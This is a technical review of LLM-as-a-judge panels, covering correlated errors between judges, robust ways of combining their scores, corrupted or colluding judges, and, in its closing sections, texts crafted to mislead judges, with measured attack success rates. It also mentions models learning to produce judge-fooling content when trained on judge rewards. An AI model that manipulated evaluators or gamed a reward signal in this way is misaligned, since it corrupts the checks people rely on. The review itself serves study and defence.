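Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The study tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items sampled from each of three sets of language-inference questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common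 label counted as correct.

Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The "if independent" row comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes at each of three difficulty levels but voted independently of the others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
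| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy (majority vote) | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel roughly ties with its best member on MNLI, loses to it on the other three datasets, and falls well short of what independent judges would achieve. Some questions are harder for all the judges, but on MNLI this explains only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when difficulty is divided more finely into ten levels.

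All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and the label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had been independent, their unanimous labels would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed, so agreement was still informative, but much less than the theorem implies.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number of judges on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Combining models from different companies didn't help much either. Their mean correlation was 0.389, compared with about 0.436 for models from the same company, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603, came from different companies.

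Ambiguity in the questions accounts for only a small part of the overlap in the models' errors. People often disagree about these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But Kohli found an effective number of only 2.67 even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

### Whether better weighting would help

Kohli also tried replacing the majority vote with more sophisticated rules. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. It closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled examples changed the result by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A third rule, which used the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse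 than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not the rule for combining them. The table only partly supports this. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting rule, and it would close 6.5 of the 14.0 missing points on SNLI, far more than any rule Kohli tried there. Weighting by accuracy probably achieved so little because the judges were similarly accurate (64% to 72% on MNLI), which makes the weights nearly equal. The results show that these rules fail, and that finding the best judge takes labelled data.

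*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a different task. Six judges scored plans in which a model calls a series of software tools, and the researchers compared these scores with a rule-based program's. On hard requests without a reference answer, the six judges combined averaged 79.5% agreement with the program, and the best single judge averaged 79.8%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to correlated failures.

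Part of the overlap came from the prompt, which told every judge to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement with the program by at most 1.0 point for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans from the two weakest. Judges that share a flawed rubric make the same error, however different the models are. The full-marks default also exaggerated how much the judges agreed with one another, which was on 92.6% of scores without a reference and 79.1% with one.

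### Thirty-two judges

A larger and newer panel doesn't escape the limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, through the same three kinds of inference question. They calculated three versions of the panel's effective size:

| Measure of effective size | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
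| Right or wrong against one correct label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Distance from the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' departures from people | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses the formula above. All three figures are lower than those for Kohli's nine judges. Working backwards from them gives mean error correlations of about 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's smaller panel. Newer models may share more of their mistakes, although this panel also has more models per company.

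In the second row, human disagreement counts as information. If people split 60/30/10 over three labels, a panel scores well by splitting its votes in the same proportions. Let J be the average squared error from using one randomly chosen person's label to estimate that split. With m people the error is J/m, so a panel with error E is as accurate as J/E people. On MNLI, J is about 0.454 and E is 0.197, so the panel is as accurate as about 2.30 people.

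The third row counts how many different ways the judges differ from the human split. If most people choose the first label, one judge may err towards the second and another towards the third, which the third measure counts as different mistakes and the first measure counts as the same one. But the third measure also scales every judge's errors to the same size, so adding a judge that is badly wrong in an unusual way raises the count while making the panel's average worse. Li and colleagues give a small example where variety rises by 14.3% and squared error rises by 25%. The first row is the most relevant for choosing a winner, since the system must settle on one answer.

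By extrapolating the second measure, the researchers estimated that 32 judges provide 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges would. Changing which judges were on a panel helped more than adding judges. The researchers formed panels of five and seven from the most accurate individual judges, then tried replacing one or two. They tested these panels on the three inference sets and a fourth set of toxic-comment judgments. In every case, at least one swap raised both accuracy (by 0.1 to 1.1 points) and variety (by 25% to 56%). These swaps removed judges ranked 1st to 6th for individual accuracy and added judges ranked 15th to 32nd. The strongest judges were partly redundant, so replacing one with a weaker judge that made different errors improved the panel.

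The accuracy gains may be partly luck, because the researchers chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the gains. They searched thousands of panels on 1,000 items, where a gain of 0.1 points is one item. The gains in variety are too large and consistent to dismiss as luck, but they also need testing on new items.

### Where panels still help

A panel's loss to the best single judge matters less when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel's 72.0%, so the panel did better than a judge chosen at random would on average. The best judge also changed with the dataset. A developer who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it led on SNLI would have got 68.3% on MNLI, almost four points below the panel.

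No single judge beat the panel in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a large test in which judges checked whether product descriptions on a shopping site supported statements such as "colour: silver". The test used seven models from different companies with three prompts each, making 21 judges, on 12,726 products. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so by the formula the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Their majority vote still matched the final labels 95.0% of the time.

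The comparison somewhat favours the panel. For 89% of the products, the majority vote agreed with the label that the researchers' software had originally assigned, so that label was assumed to be correct. An expert checked 400 of these cases and found that 3.0% of the labels were wrong. A single judge that gave the correct label in one of those cases would have been marked wrong.

Scarinci and colleagues also found that three models with one prompt each were more accurate (91.8%) than one model with three wordings of the prompt (89.9%). This is consistent with Kohli's finding that mixing companies helps little, because Kohli compared different models from the same company with models from different companies. Using different models is worthwhile, but choosing them from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

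More judges can also make scores more consistent without making them more correct. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) reports that the reliability of scores for a chatbot rose from 0.29 with one judge to 0.93 with 32, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Each judge held its own conversation with the chatbot, so they weren't scoring the same text. All 32 were the same model playing different characters. This kind of reliability counts anything the judges share as signal, so a bias in the underlying model would raise it just as real quality does.

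### Modelling the shared error

Another reply is to estimate the shared error and remove it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture of the text's true quality, a few hidden influences that affect several judges at once (such as a liking for long answers), and noise. Their method uses no human labels. For numerical scores, it works as follows:

1. Collect all the judges' scores for many texts and calculate how the scores vary together.
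2. Invert that table of covariances, which shows how closely each pair of judges is linked once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
3. Split the result into two parts. One has a few direct links between particular judges, and the other reflects a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.
4. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality, and weight the judges according to how closely they follow it.

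A second version, for labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are known. It then recovers those factors from how the groups' verdicts coincide. Across 12 benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% less error than other combining methods.

CARE's weak point is step 4, which assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges with the strongest bias. Like BT-σ, it can't detect this from the scores alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated texts to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt.

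Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as simpler rules, but didn't test this. In Kohli's results, about half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong came from labelling sentences as contradictory when they weren't. This gives some reason for optimism, because a consistent shared error is easier to correct than unrelated mistakes.

### When every judge agrees and is wrong

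Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a warning sign and send only disputed cases for further checking, but this misses errors that all the judges share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small judges to accept or reject short factual claims without looking anything up. Half the claims were true, and the other half had a changed number or a swapped name that made them false.

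The judges tended to miss the same false claims, with correlations of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for swapped names. Zhou and Lin then looked at the false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had spotted. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with changed numbers, 3.13 times the rate expected from independent errors. They unanimously accepted only 3.1% of those with swapped names, but this was 18.13 times the expected rate, because independent judges would almost never have all missed the same claim.

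The table compares ways of handling the claims with changed numbers. Checking means the same three judges decide again using a trusted reference.

| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checking | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Accept only if unanimous | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Check when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Check every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% |
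| Check every claim | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the claims that judges dispute leaves the same false claims as requiring unanimity, namely those that every judge accepted. Checking accepted claims removes these false claims. For best-of-n selection, the equivalent would be to check the winning text against a source even when every judge prefers it, which takes only one check per prompt.

The perfect results came from an easy test, in which each false claim directly contradicted its reference. On scientific claims, where the references matched the claims less directly, they reduced unanimous false acceptances from 10 in 190 to none. With passages from a simple search tool instead of trusted references, the majority's false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. Larger judges didn't replace references, since without references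 a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, about twice as many as the small panel.

### From classification to choosing among texts

Most of this evidence comes from classification, where a judge assigns a label to one item. Shared error could be either less or more harmful when judges choose among texts. If every judge overrates all the candidates for a prompt by one point, their errors are highly correlated but the same candidate still wins. Only errors that favour one candidate over another can change the choice, such as a shared preference for the longest answer or a shared failure to notice a factual mistake.

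Kohli's RewardBench test is the closest to text selection because the judges compared two answers. Its effective number was 1.99, the lowest of the four. The eight-judge panel that ranked news summaries in the study by Qian and colleagues fits the same pattern, since even with reliability weighting it only matched its best member. But RewardBench pairs have a known winner, which best-of-n candidates often lack, and Kohli cautions that correlations may differ for open-ended text.

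A developer can measure the correlation that matters for selection using a sample of prompts whose candidates people have scored. For each judge and prompt, the developer subtracts the judge's average error across the candidates from its error on each one, which removes any tendency to overrate them all equally. The developer then correlates the remaining errors between judges and puts the mean correlation into the formula to get the effective number for choosing among those candidates. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

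## When individual judges fail or are corrupted

Averaging suits errors that scatter around the right answer. It is less suited to a judge whose scores no longer reflect the quality of the text, for example because the parser can't read its output, it gives every text top marks, or someone has tampered with it. The damage then depends on how far a single judge can move the combined result.

In the three-judge example, suppose an honest Judge 1 would have given text A a 6. A's scores would then be 6, 6 and 5, against 7, 7 and 6 for B, and the mean, the median, the Borda count and Kemeny-Young would all pick B. Raising Judge 1's score for A from 6 to 10 lifts A's mean from 5.67 to 7.0, above B's 6.67, so the mean picks A. A's median is still 6, and the other three rules still pick B.

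Those rules hold up here partly because only one score changed. If Judge 1 also lowers B from 7 to 1, B's median drops to 6 and ties with A's. Judge 1's ranking becomes A > C > B, so all three texts have three Borda points each. Under Kemeny-Young, the pairwise majorities form a cycle, and three orders with three different winners fit the rankings equally well. A tie-break then decides the outcome under all three rules. One corrupted judge in three can't push a median outside the range of the other two judges' scores, but a shift within that range can change the winner when the candidates are close.

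### Contamination and the breakdown point

Acharya and colleagues describe failing judges with a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. For each text, judge i returns a corrupted score, which can be any value, with probability αᵢ, its contamination rate. Otherwise it returns the text's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The system receives the scores with no indication of which ones are corrupted.

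The breakdown point of a combining rule is the smallest share of corrupted judges that can move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, this is one judge out of N, because one extreme score can move the mean by any amount. The median tolerates corrupted judges as long as they make up fewer than half of the panel, which means one on a panel of three, two on a panel of five and four on a panel of nine. Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three gives no extra protection, since two corrupted judges out of four can move the median arbitrarily far.

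No rule for combining scores can tolerate a corrupted majority of judges without outside information, because that majority can return exactly the scores that an honest panel would give to a text of different quality.

### How RoPoLL combines scores

RoPoLL, the method that Acharya and colleagues propose, keeps the panel and replaces the mean with the geometric median. Their case against the mean starts from a formula for its average error. Let y be the text's true quality and μᵢ the average score that judge i returns when it is corrupted. Then

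average error of the mean = (α₁(μ₁ − y) + … + α_N(μ_N − y)) / N

Suppose a text's true quality is 6 and one judge out of three is corrupted 10% of the time. If its corrupted score is 10, the mean is 0.13 points too high on average. If its corrupted score is 1,000, the mean is 33 points too high on average. A larger panel dilutes the error, but an attacker can offset this by raising the corrupted score in proportion, so no panel size limits the error.

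The formula also shows why adding judges doesn't help when every judge fails at the same rate. If each judge returns 0 on 5% of texts, the mean is 5% too low on average, whether the panel has three judges or 300.

The geometric median has no general formula when judges return several scores per text, so a program finds it by repeated reweighting:

1. Treat each judge's scores as a point, and start from the mean of the points.
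2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Move to the weighted mean of the judges' points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point stops moving.

Suppose two judges score a text (7, 6) and (6, 7) for accuracy and clarity, and a parsing failure turns the third judge's scores into (0, 0). Starting from the mean, (4.33, 4.33), one round of reweighting moves the estimate to (5.17, 5.17) and the next to (5.72, 5.72). It settles at the geometric median, (6.21, 6.21), where the third judge's weight has fallen from a third to about 4%. Replacing (0, 0) with (−1,000, −1,000) would leave the median unchanged, because each judge pulls on it with the same force at any distance. The calculation takes microseconds, which is negligible next to the judges' running time.

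For the many best-of-n systems that ask for only one overall score per text, the practical advice is simply to use the ordinary median.

### What the guarantee covers

The strongest part of RoPoLL's guarantee is geometric. If more than half of the judges' points lie within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within a fixed multiple of r, wherever the other points are. When a share α of the judges lies outside that distance, the multiple is

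(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

This is 1.15 for one judge in three and 1.34 for two in five, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the probability that enough judges are that close, but the bound is weak for small panels. For N independent judges, it is 1 − e^(−Nβ²/2), where β is a safety margin smaller than ½ − α. With three judges, the bound can't exceed 31% even if nothing is corrupted.

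For correlated judges, the lower limit becomes 1 − 1/(β² × the effective number of judges), which is positive only when the effective number is above four. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 in whether their judges' scores fell close to the reference. Those correlations cap the effective number at about 2.2, so the formula gives no guarantee for these judges at any panel size. This contradicts the paper's claim that the result is non-trivial for three judges.

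The distance r also does not shrink as the panel grows. According to the conference abstract, the error falls as judges are added, but the workshop paper notes that the theorem behind that claim is incorrect. The paper also proves that contamination leaves some error that no combining rule can remove, however many judges there are.

### What the experiments found

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges ranging from 4 to 675 billion parameters. They used three datasets:

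- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 texts that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 texts that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 has 100 pairs of answers, each with a single preference score from −4 to 4.

They formed four panels of three judges, each totaling between 21 and 89 billion parameters. They replaced each judge's score for each text with a corrupted one at rates from 0 to 50%, and measured the root-mean-square distance between the combined scores and the reference scores. The table compares RoPoLL with the mean of the same panel.

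| Injected corruption | Replacement scores | RoPoLL compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute, as after a parsing failure | Within about 0.3 points either way |
| Inverted | The true scores mirrored on the scale | Within about 0.3 points either way |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest possible score on each attribute, at random | About 19% less error for one panel at 30% corruption |
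| Far outliers | Values centred 10 points above the truth, with extreme variation | 10 to 1,000 times less error |

The 19% gain came from a panel with 38 billion parameters on HelpSteer 2, where RoPoLL had an error of 1.18 and the mean had an error of about 1.45. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 when 30% of its scores were corrupted in the same way. This comparison mostly shows the value of extra judgments. Running the large judge three times and taking the median might give similar protection, as long as failures on different runs are independent.

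RoPoLL loses little accuracy when no scores are corrupted. Its error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. In another control, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the true scores plus moderate random noise. All the combining rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, and the mean had a slight advantage. RoPoLL's benefit therefore depends on corrupted scores being biased. The control also shows how inaccurate the working judges were, since the noisy true scores were more accurate than theirs.

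Those judges also broke the model's assumption that a working judge is right on average, and a median can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. On UltraFeedback, Gemma 4B's scores were 0.50 to 0.73 points too high on every attribute, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers tested only for reference, were 0.52 to 0.80 too low.

The zeros test is the most realistic, because parsing failures happen without an attacker. Across the 13 judges, the average failure rate was 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and there were almost no failures on UltraFeedback. The paper reports a 33% rate for its smallest judge on HelpSteer 3, but its chart of the same 13 judges peaks at 16%.

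Acharya and colleagues say the gap between the methods is small when failed judges return 0 because these corruptions can preserve the mean. That could apply to HelpSteer 3, where zero is the middle of the scale, but not to the other two datasets. The size of the panel is a better explanation. Suppose three judges would each give a text the correct score of 3, but any judge that fails returns 0. If one fails, the mean drops to 2 and the median stays at 3. If two fail, the mean drops to 1 and the median drops to 0.

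Root-mean-square error weights large misses heavily, so in this simple case the mean has less error than the median when more than one score in six is corrupted, and more error below that rate. The natural failure rates are mostly well below one in six.

### Scores that stay on the scale

RoPoLL's largest gains come from tests with scores that no working system should accept. At 40% corruption with far outliers on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and RoPoLL's was about 9.2. The scale runs only from 0 to 4, so even RoPoLL's result was useless. A parser that rejected scores outside the scale would have caught nearly all of these outliers. The RoPoLL paper assumes that model judges give scores within the scale. Some real scores did fall outside it, but the lowest on HelpSteer 2 was only −1.

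On a bounded scale, one of N judges can move the mean by at most the scale's range divided by N. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 3 points for a panel of three and 1 point for a panel of nine. The gap between two texts' scores can shift by twice as much, because a corrupted judge can raise one score and lower the other. A weighted mean gives the most trusted judge the most influence. A judge with a weight of 0.4 can move a score by up to 3.6 points, and it can fail on the next text even if it did well on earlier ones.

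On a bounded scale, the mean never breaks down in the formal sense, but it is still unsafe because best-of-n candidates are often less than a point apart.

### From score error to the selected text

RoPoLL's experiments measured score error and didn't test which text a system would select, and a rule with less score error can still lead to a worse selection. HelpSteer 3 comes closest to testing selection because each example compares two answers, but the experiments on it measured only the error in the size of the preference.

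If one of three judges gives every candidate a 10, the mean still selects the text that the other two score highest on average, because every total rises by the same amount. The median, however, becomes the higher of the other two scores. Suppose those two judges give text A scores of 6 and 3 and give text B two 5s. The mean selects B, 6.67 to 6.33, while the median selects A, 6 to 5. For both texts, the median is closer than the mean to the average of those two judges' scores, but it selects the text they scored lower on average.

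Occasional failures affect the mean more. Suppose that each of three judges independently returns 0 on 3.4% of texts, the average rate on HelpSteer 3, and that the candidates are close enough for one zero to eliminate the best. A single judge would lose the best candidate 3.4% of the time. Averaging three judges would be worse, losing it 9.8% of the time, because a failure by any judge is enough. Taking the median would lose it only 0.3% of the time. A system can usually detect a parsing failure, so it can also treat the score as missing and call the judge again.

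In best-of-n selection, scoring a candidate too high does more harm than scoring one too low, because a candidate wrongly given a 10 may win however bad it is, while a wrong 0 matters only if the candidate was the best. Scoring more candidates makes at least one wrong high score more likely. The table shows how often corrupted scores would form a majority if each score were corrupted independently.

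| Judges | One text, 10% of scores corrupted | One text, 30% of scores corrupted | At least one of 16 candidates, 10% of scores corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 13% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 1.4% |

Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges because a fourth barely improved accuracy in their tests. Protection against independent failures keeps improving well beyond three judges, so designers who expect such failures have a reason to use five or more.

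The table somewhat overstates the risk, because a corrupted majority doesn't always break the median. If two judges fail and return 0 and 10, the median of three is still the honest judge's score. Corrupted judges do the most damage when they err in the same direction.

### How far one ballot can move a ranking

Rankings prevent a judge from giving an extreme score, but one judge can still have a large effect on a Borda count. With n texts, a corrupted judge who ranks A first and B last gives A a lead of n − 1 points over B, while an honest judge who ranks B first and A second gives B a lead of only one point.

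In a Borda count with four texts and three judges, one corrupted judge can overrule the other two. If the corrupted judge ranks A first and B last, and both honest judges rank B first and A second, A wins with 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points to B's 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. With 16 texts, one corrupted judge can overrule 14 honest ones in the same way. Generating more candidates therefore makes a Borda count easier to rig, even if the extra candidates are poor.

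Kemeny-Young would pick B in both cases, because a majority of judges still prefers B to every other text. Each judge has one vote in each head-to-head comparison, so a corrupted judge can reverse a comparison only when the other judges are evenly or almost evenly split.

Close comparisons are common, though, and *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) shows how much harm they can do. Two rankings of the same texts can't be arbitrarily far apart, so the usual breakdown point has the same problem as it does on a bounded rating scale. The researchers replace it with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of rankings an attacker must change to move the consensus by a chosen distance, measured as the share of pairs that swap order.

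In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the rankings reverses more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny-Young consensus. When the voters are almost indifferent, a small change in the rankings can turn the consensus into its exact reverse. When nearly all voters give the same ranking, an attacker has to change a large share of the rankings to alter the consensus. If the voters agree on everything except the order of two neighbouring items, an attacker can swap those two by changing a few rankings, but has to change many more to alter anything else.

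Goibert and colleagues also compared Kemeny-Young with Borda and a third rule, and none was the most robust at every distance. Kemeny-Young's advantage in the example with 16 texts therefore depends on the honest judges agreeing. One judge also has much more than 5% of the vote on a small panel, with a third on a panel of three and 11% on a panel of nine.

Their remedy is to allow ties. The method starts from an ordinary consensus ranking and merges items when the vote between them is close to 50–50. It merges a group only if every pair in the group is close, because voters may split 52–48 between B and C and 51–49 between C and D but 70–30 between B and D. In simulations with four items, allowing ties made the consensus much harder to change and barely worsened its fit to the voters' rankings. It had no effect when the voters were almost unanimous or almost indifferent.

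Best-of-n selection needs one winner, so a tie for first place must be broken. A tie indicates that the leading texts are too close for this panel to separate reliably. The system can then add more judges or choose at random, so an attacker is not guaranteed to win.

### Corrupted voters in pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparisons have the same limit of one half. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies voters who compare objects in pairs. Honest voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, while corrupted ones know the objects' true strengths, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate.

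They first examine Rank Centrality, a standard method that estimates objects' strengths from a random walk that tends to move from losing objects to winning ones. If a fixed share of voters is corrupted, those voters can keep the estimates far from the truth by always choosing the weaker object, no matter how many votes are collected.

Their own algorithm filters the voters before it estimates the strengths. For each object, it asks the same group of voters to compare that object with several others. For every possible pattern of wins and losses across those comparisons, it then looks for voters whose answers lean unusually far from the typical voter's. If a pattern has more of these outliers than chance would explain, the algorithm removes them. It tries to identify only the corrupted voters who could noticeably distort the result.

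Datar and colleagues prove that this gives reliable strengths with high probability as long as corrupted voters are a minority by some fixed margin. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed for all possible strengths once half the voters are corrupted, because the corrupted voters can then make two different sets of strengths produce the same pattern of votes.

The positive result doesn't carry over directly to panels of model judges, because it needs far more voters than a panel has. If each of 16 texts is compared with the other 15 and 20% of the voters are corrupted, the theorem requires 750 voters per comparison. It also assumes that each text has the same strength for every honest voter and that honest voters err independently. Model judges have different preferences and overlapping errors, so a filter like this could remove an honest judge with unusual preferences.

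### Judges that coordinate

Filters that remove outliers work best when the corrupted scores are scattered. Coordinated scores can pull the centre towards themselves, making the honest scores the outliers. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this for a system in which people and organisations run a benchmark and report the results. The system discards reports whose distance from the median is too large relative to the typical distance, then averages the rest.

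The researchers took 100 existing scores for one model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and replaced between 10% and 50% of them with the same inflated score. At 10%, the average rose from 71.90 to 72.70, above a rival model's 72.46. At 50%, the filter kept all 50 inflated scores and only ten of the honest ones, so 83.3% of the remaining scores were false. The confidence interval narrowed as the average moved further from the true value.

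Part of the problem is that the system filters the reports and then takes a mean. With ten inflated reports out of 100, a plain median would still fall at about the 56th percentile of the honest reports. The mean moved further than that might suggest, probably because the inflated score was close enough to the median to pass the filter. With half the reports inflated, a plain median would fail too.

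The system also requires participants to commit to a score before seeing anyone else's, and it pays more for scores closer to the median. Yang and colleagues point out that neither measure stops participants from agreeing on a false score in advance. If enough of them do, the payments reward the false reports.

Model judges can fail together without colluding. Acharya and colleagues treat failures as independent in their main model, but the judges on a panel normally share a parser. A bug in that parser could corrupt every judge's score for the same text, and so could a compromised service that relays all the calls. Giving each judge a separate parser and connection would make the independence assumption more realistic and cost much less than adding judges.

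## When the text is written to mislead the judges

A misleading text reaches every judge, whereas an attack on one judge leaves the rest of the panel working normally. In the three-judge example, the honest scores are 6, 6 and 5 for text A, 7, 7 and 6 for B, and 4, 8 and 4 for C. If something in A adds 3 points to its score from every judge, its scores become 9, 9 and 8. All three judges then rank A first, so it wins under the mean, the median, the Borda count and Kemeny-Young. The median's breakdown point doesn't help, because it applies only when most judges are still sound. The judges also agree about A as closely as before, so a check for disagreement would not detect the problem.

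The panel's protection depends on how many judges the same text misleads. If A gains 3 points from Judge 1 only, B still has the higher median, and A and B tie at a mean of 6.67. If A gains 3 points from each of Judges 1 and 2, it wins under both rules.

In best-of-n selection, the candidates usually come from the system's own model, but they can still contain misleading content from a user's request or a web page that the model quotes. A model can also produce such content without anyone intending harm, if its training rewarded whatever a similar judge scored highly.

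### Whether one text misleads several judges

The evidence is mixed on whether text altered to mislead one judge also misleads others. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, altered texts to raise their scores from one small model, then gave them to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. The alterations raised scores from nearly all of these judges when they rated how well a reply continued a conversation. The alterations worked less well on the more capable judges when they rated overall quality, and had mixed success with news summaries.

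Some failures are common to many judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), general-purpose judges including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet marked some answers as correct even though they had almost no content. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted one such answer 60 to 90% of the time.

Newer judges resist crude manipulation better if they are large enough. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) told judges to ignore any claims about grading that appeared in the answers. Adding such claims raised Claude Haiku's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it counted them against the answer. The same claims made the small Qwen3.5-4B reverse 77.3% of the verdicts it had got right. But a subtler manipulation, which made answers look better supported than they were, changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that generates text, including Claude Opus with extended thinking.

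Even if a manipulation misleads several judges at similar rates, it may not mislead them on the same texts. If it misleads each of three judges independently 30% of the time, it misleads a majority 21.6% of the time. If it misleads all three on the same texts, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, and the panel resists the manipulation no better than a single judge.

### Scoring texts alone or comparing them

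Raina and colleagues found that scoring texts one at a time was much more vulnerable to their alterations than comparing texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the alterations raised the average score the small model gave summaries from 3.73 to 4.74, and the altered summary ranked first of 16 almost every time. When the same model compared texts in pairs, the alterations raised the altered text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to manipulate than individual scores because an alteration has to work against every competing text.

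Later work doesn't support this as a general rule. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added superficial features that judges tend to like, which reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. The two studies tested different manipulations, which probably explains much of the conflict. An attractive but irrelevant feature may stand out more when a judge sees two similar answers side by side.

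Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, appear to agree with the 2024 study. In results from the revised version of their test suite, RobustJudge, the strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time against separate scoring and 51.06% against comparison.

However, the two figures count different events. A poor answer had to beat a good reference answer in the comparison test, but in the scoring test its score only had to rise relative to an automatic measure of its quality. A rise from 2 to 3 could count as a success, and so could an unchanged score if the measured quality fell. The results therefore don't show which method is safer. The comparison test was also easier than real best-of-n selection, where the candidates are usually much closer in quality.

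Li and colleagues also had one judge, OpenChat-3.5, pick the best of two to ten candidates, one of which was manipulated. The manipulated text won less often with three candidates than with two, and its success generally stayed lower in larger sets. Adding candidates may not help when they all come from one model, because several could contain the same misleading content.

### How much the judge, task and prompt matter

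RobustJudge covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models, and its results vary widely. Judges comparing a manipulated answer with a good one failed to choose the good one 74.0% of the time for code summaries and 69.6% for news summaries. The failure rate was about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual recall, where correctness is easier to determine. Al Masoud and colleagues, describing the earlier version, report that translation was far more vulnerable than mathematics. In the revised version, the failure rate for translation is 35.3%, only a few points higher than for mathematics.

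Individual judges differed widely from these averages. On mathematics, the failure rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B. A separate test covered ten judges that scored texts one at a time. The most resistant was JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, but attacks against it succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, ranging from 26.7% to 95.8% depending on the attack.

Success rates are also a poor guide to how far scores move. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 82.8% of the time but raised the scores it gave by only about 1.2 points out of 10, after allowing for changes in the text's quality. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 92.1% and 2.6 points. Even the smaller increase could change which candidate wins when their scores are less than a point apart.

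The judging prompt can matter as much as the model. The table shows how often one attack made each judge fail to choose the better of two translations.

| Judging prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 0% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 73.3% |

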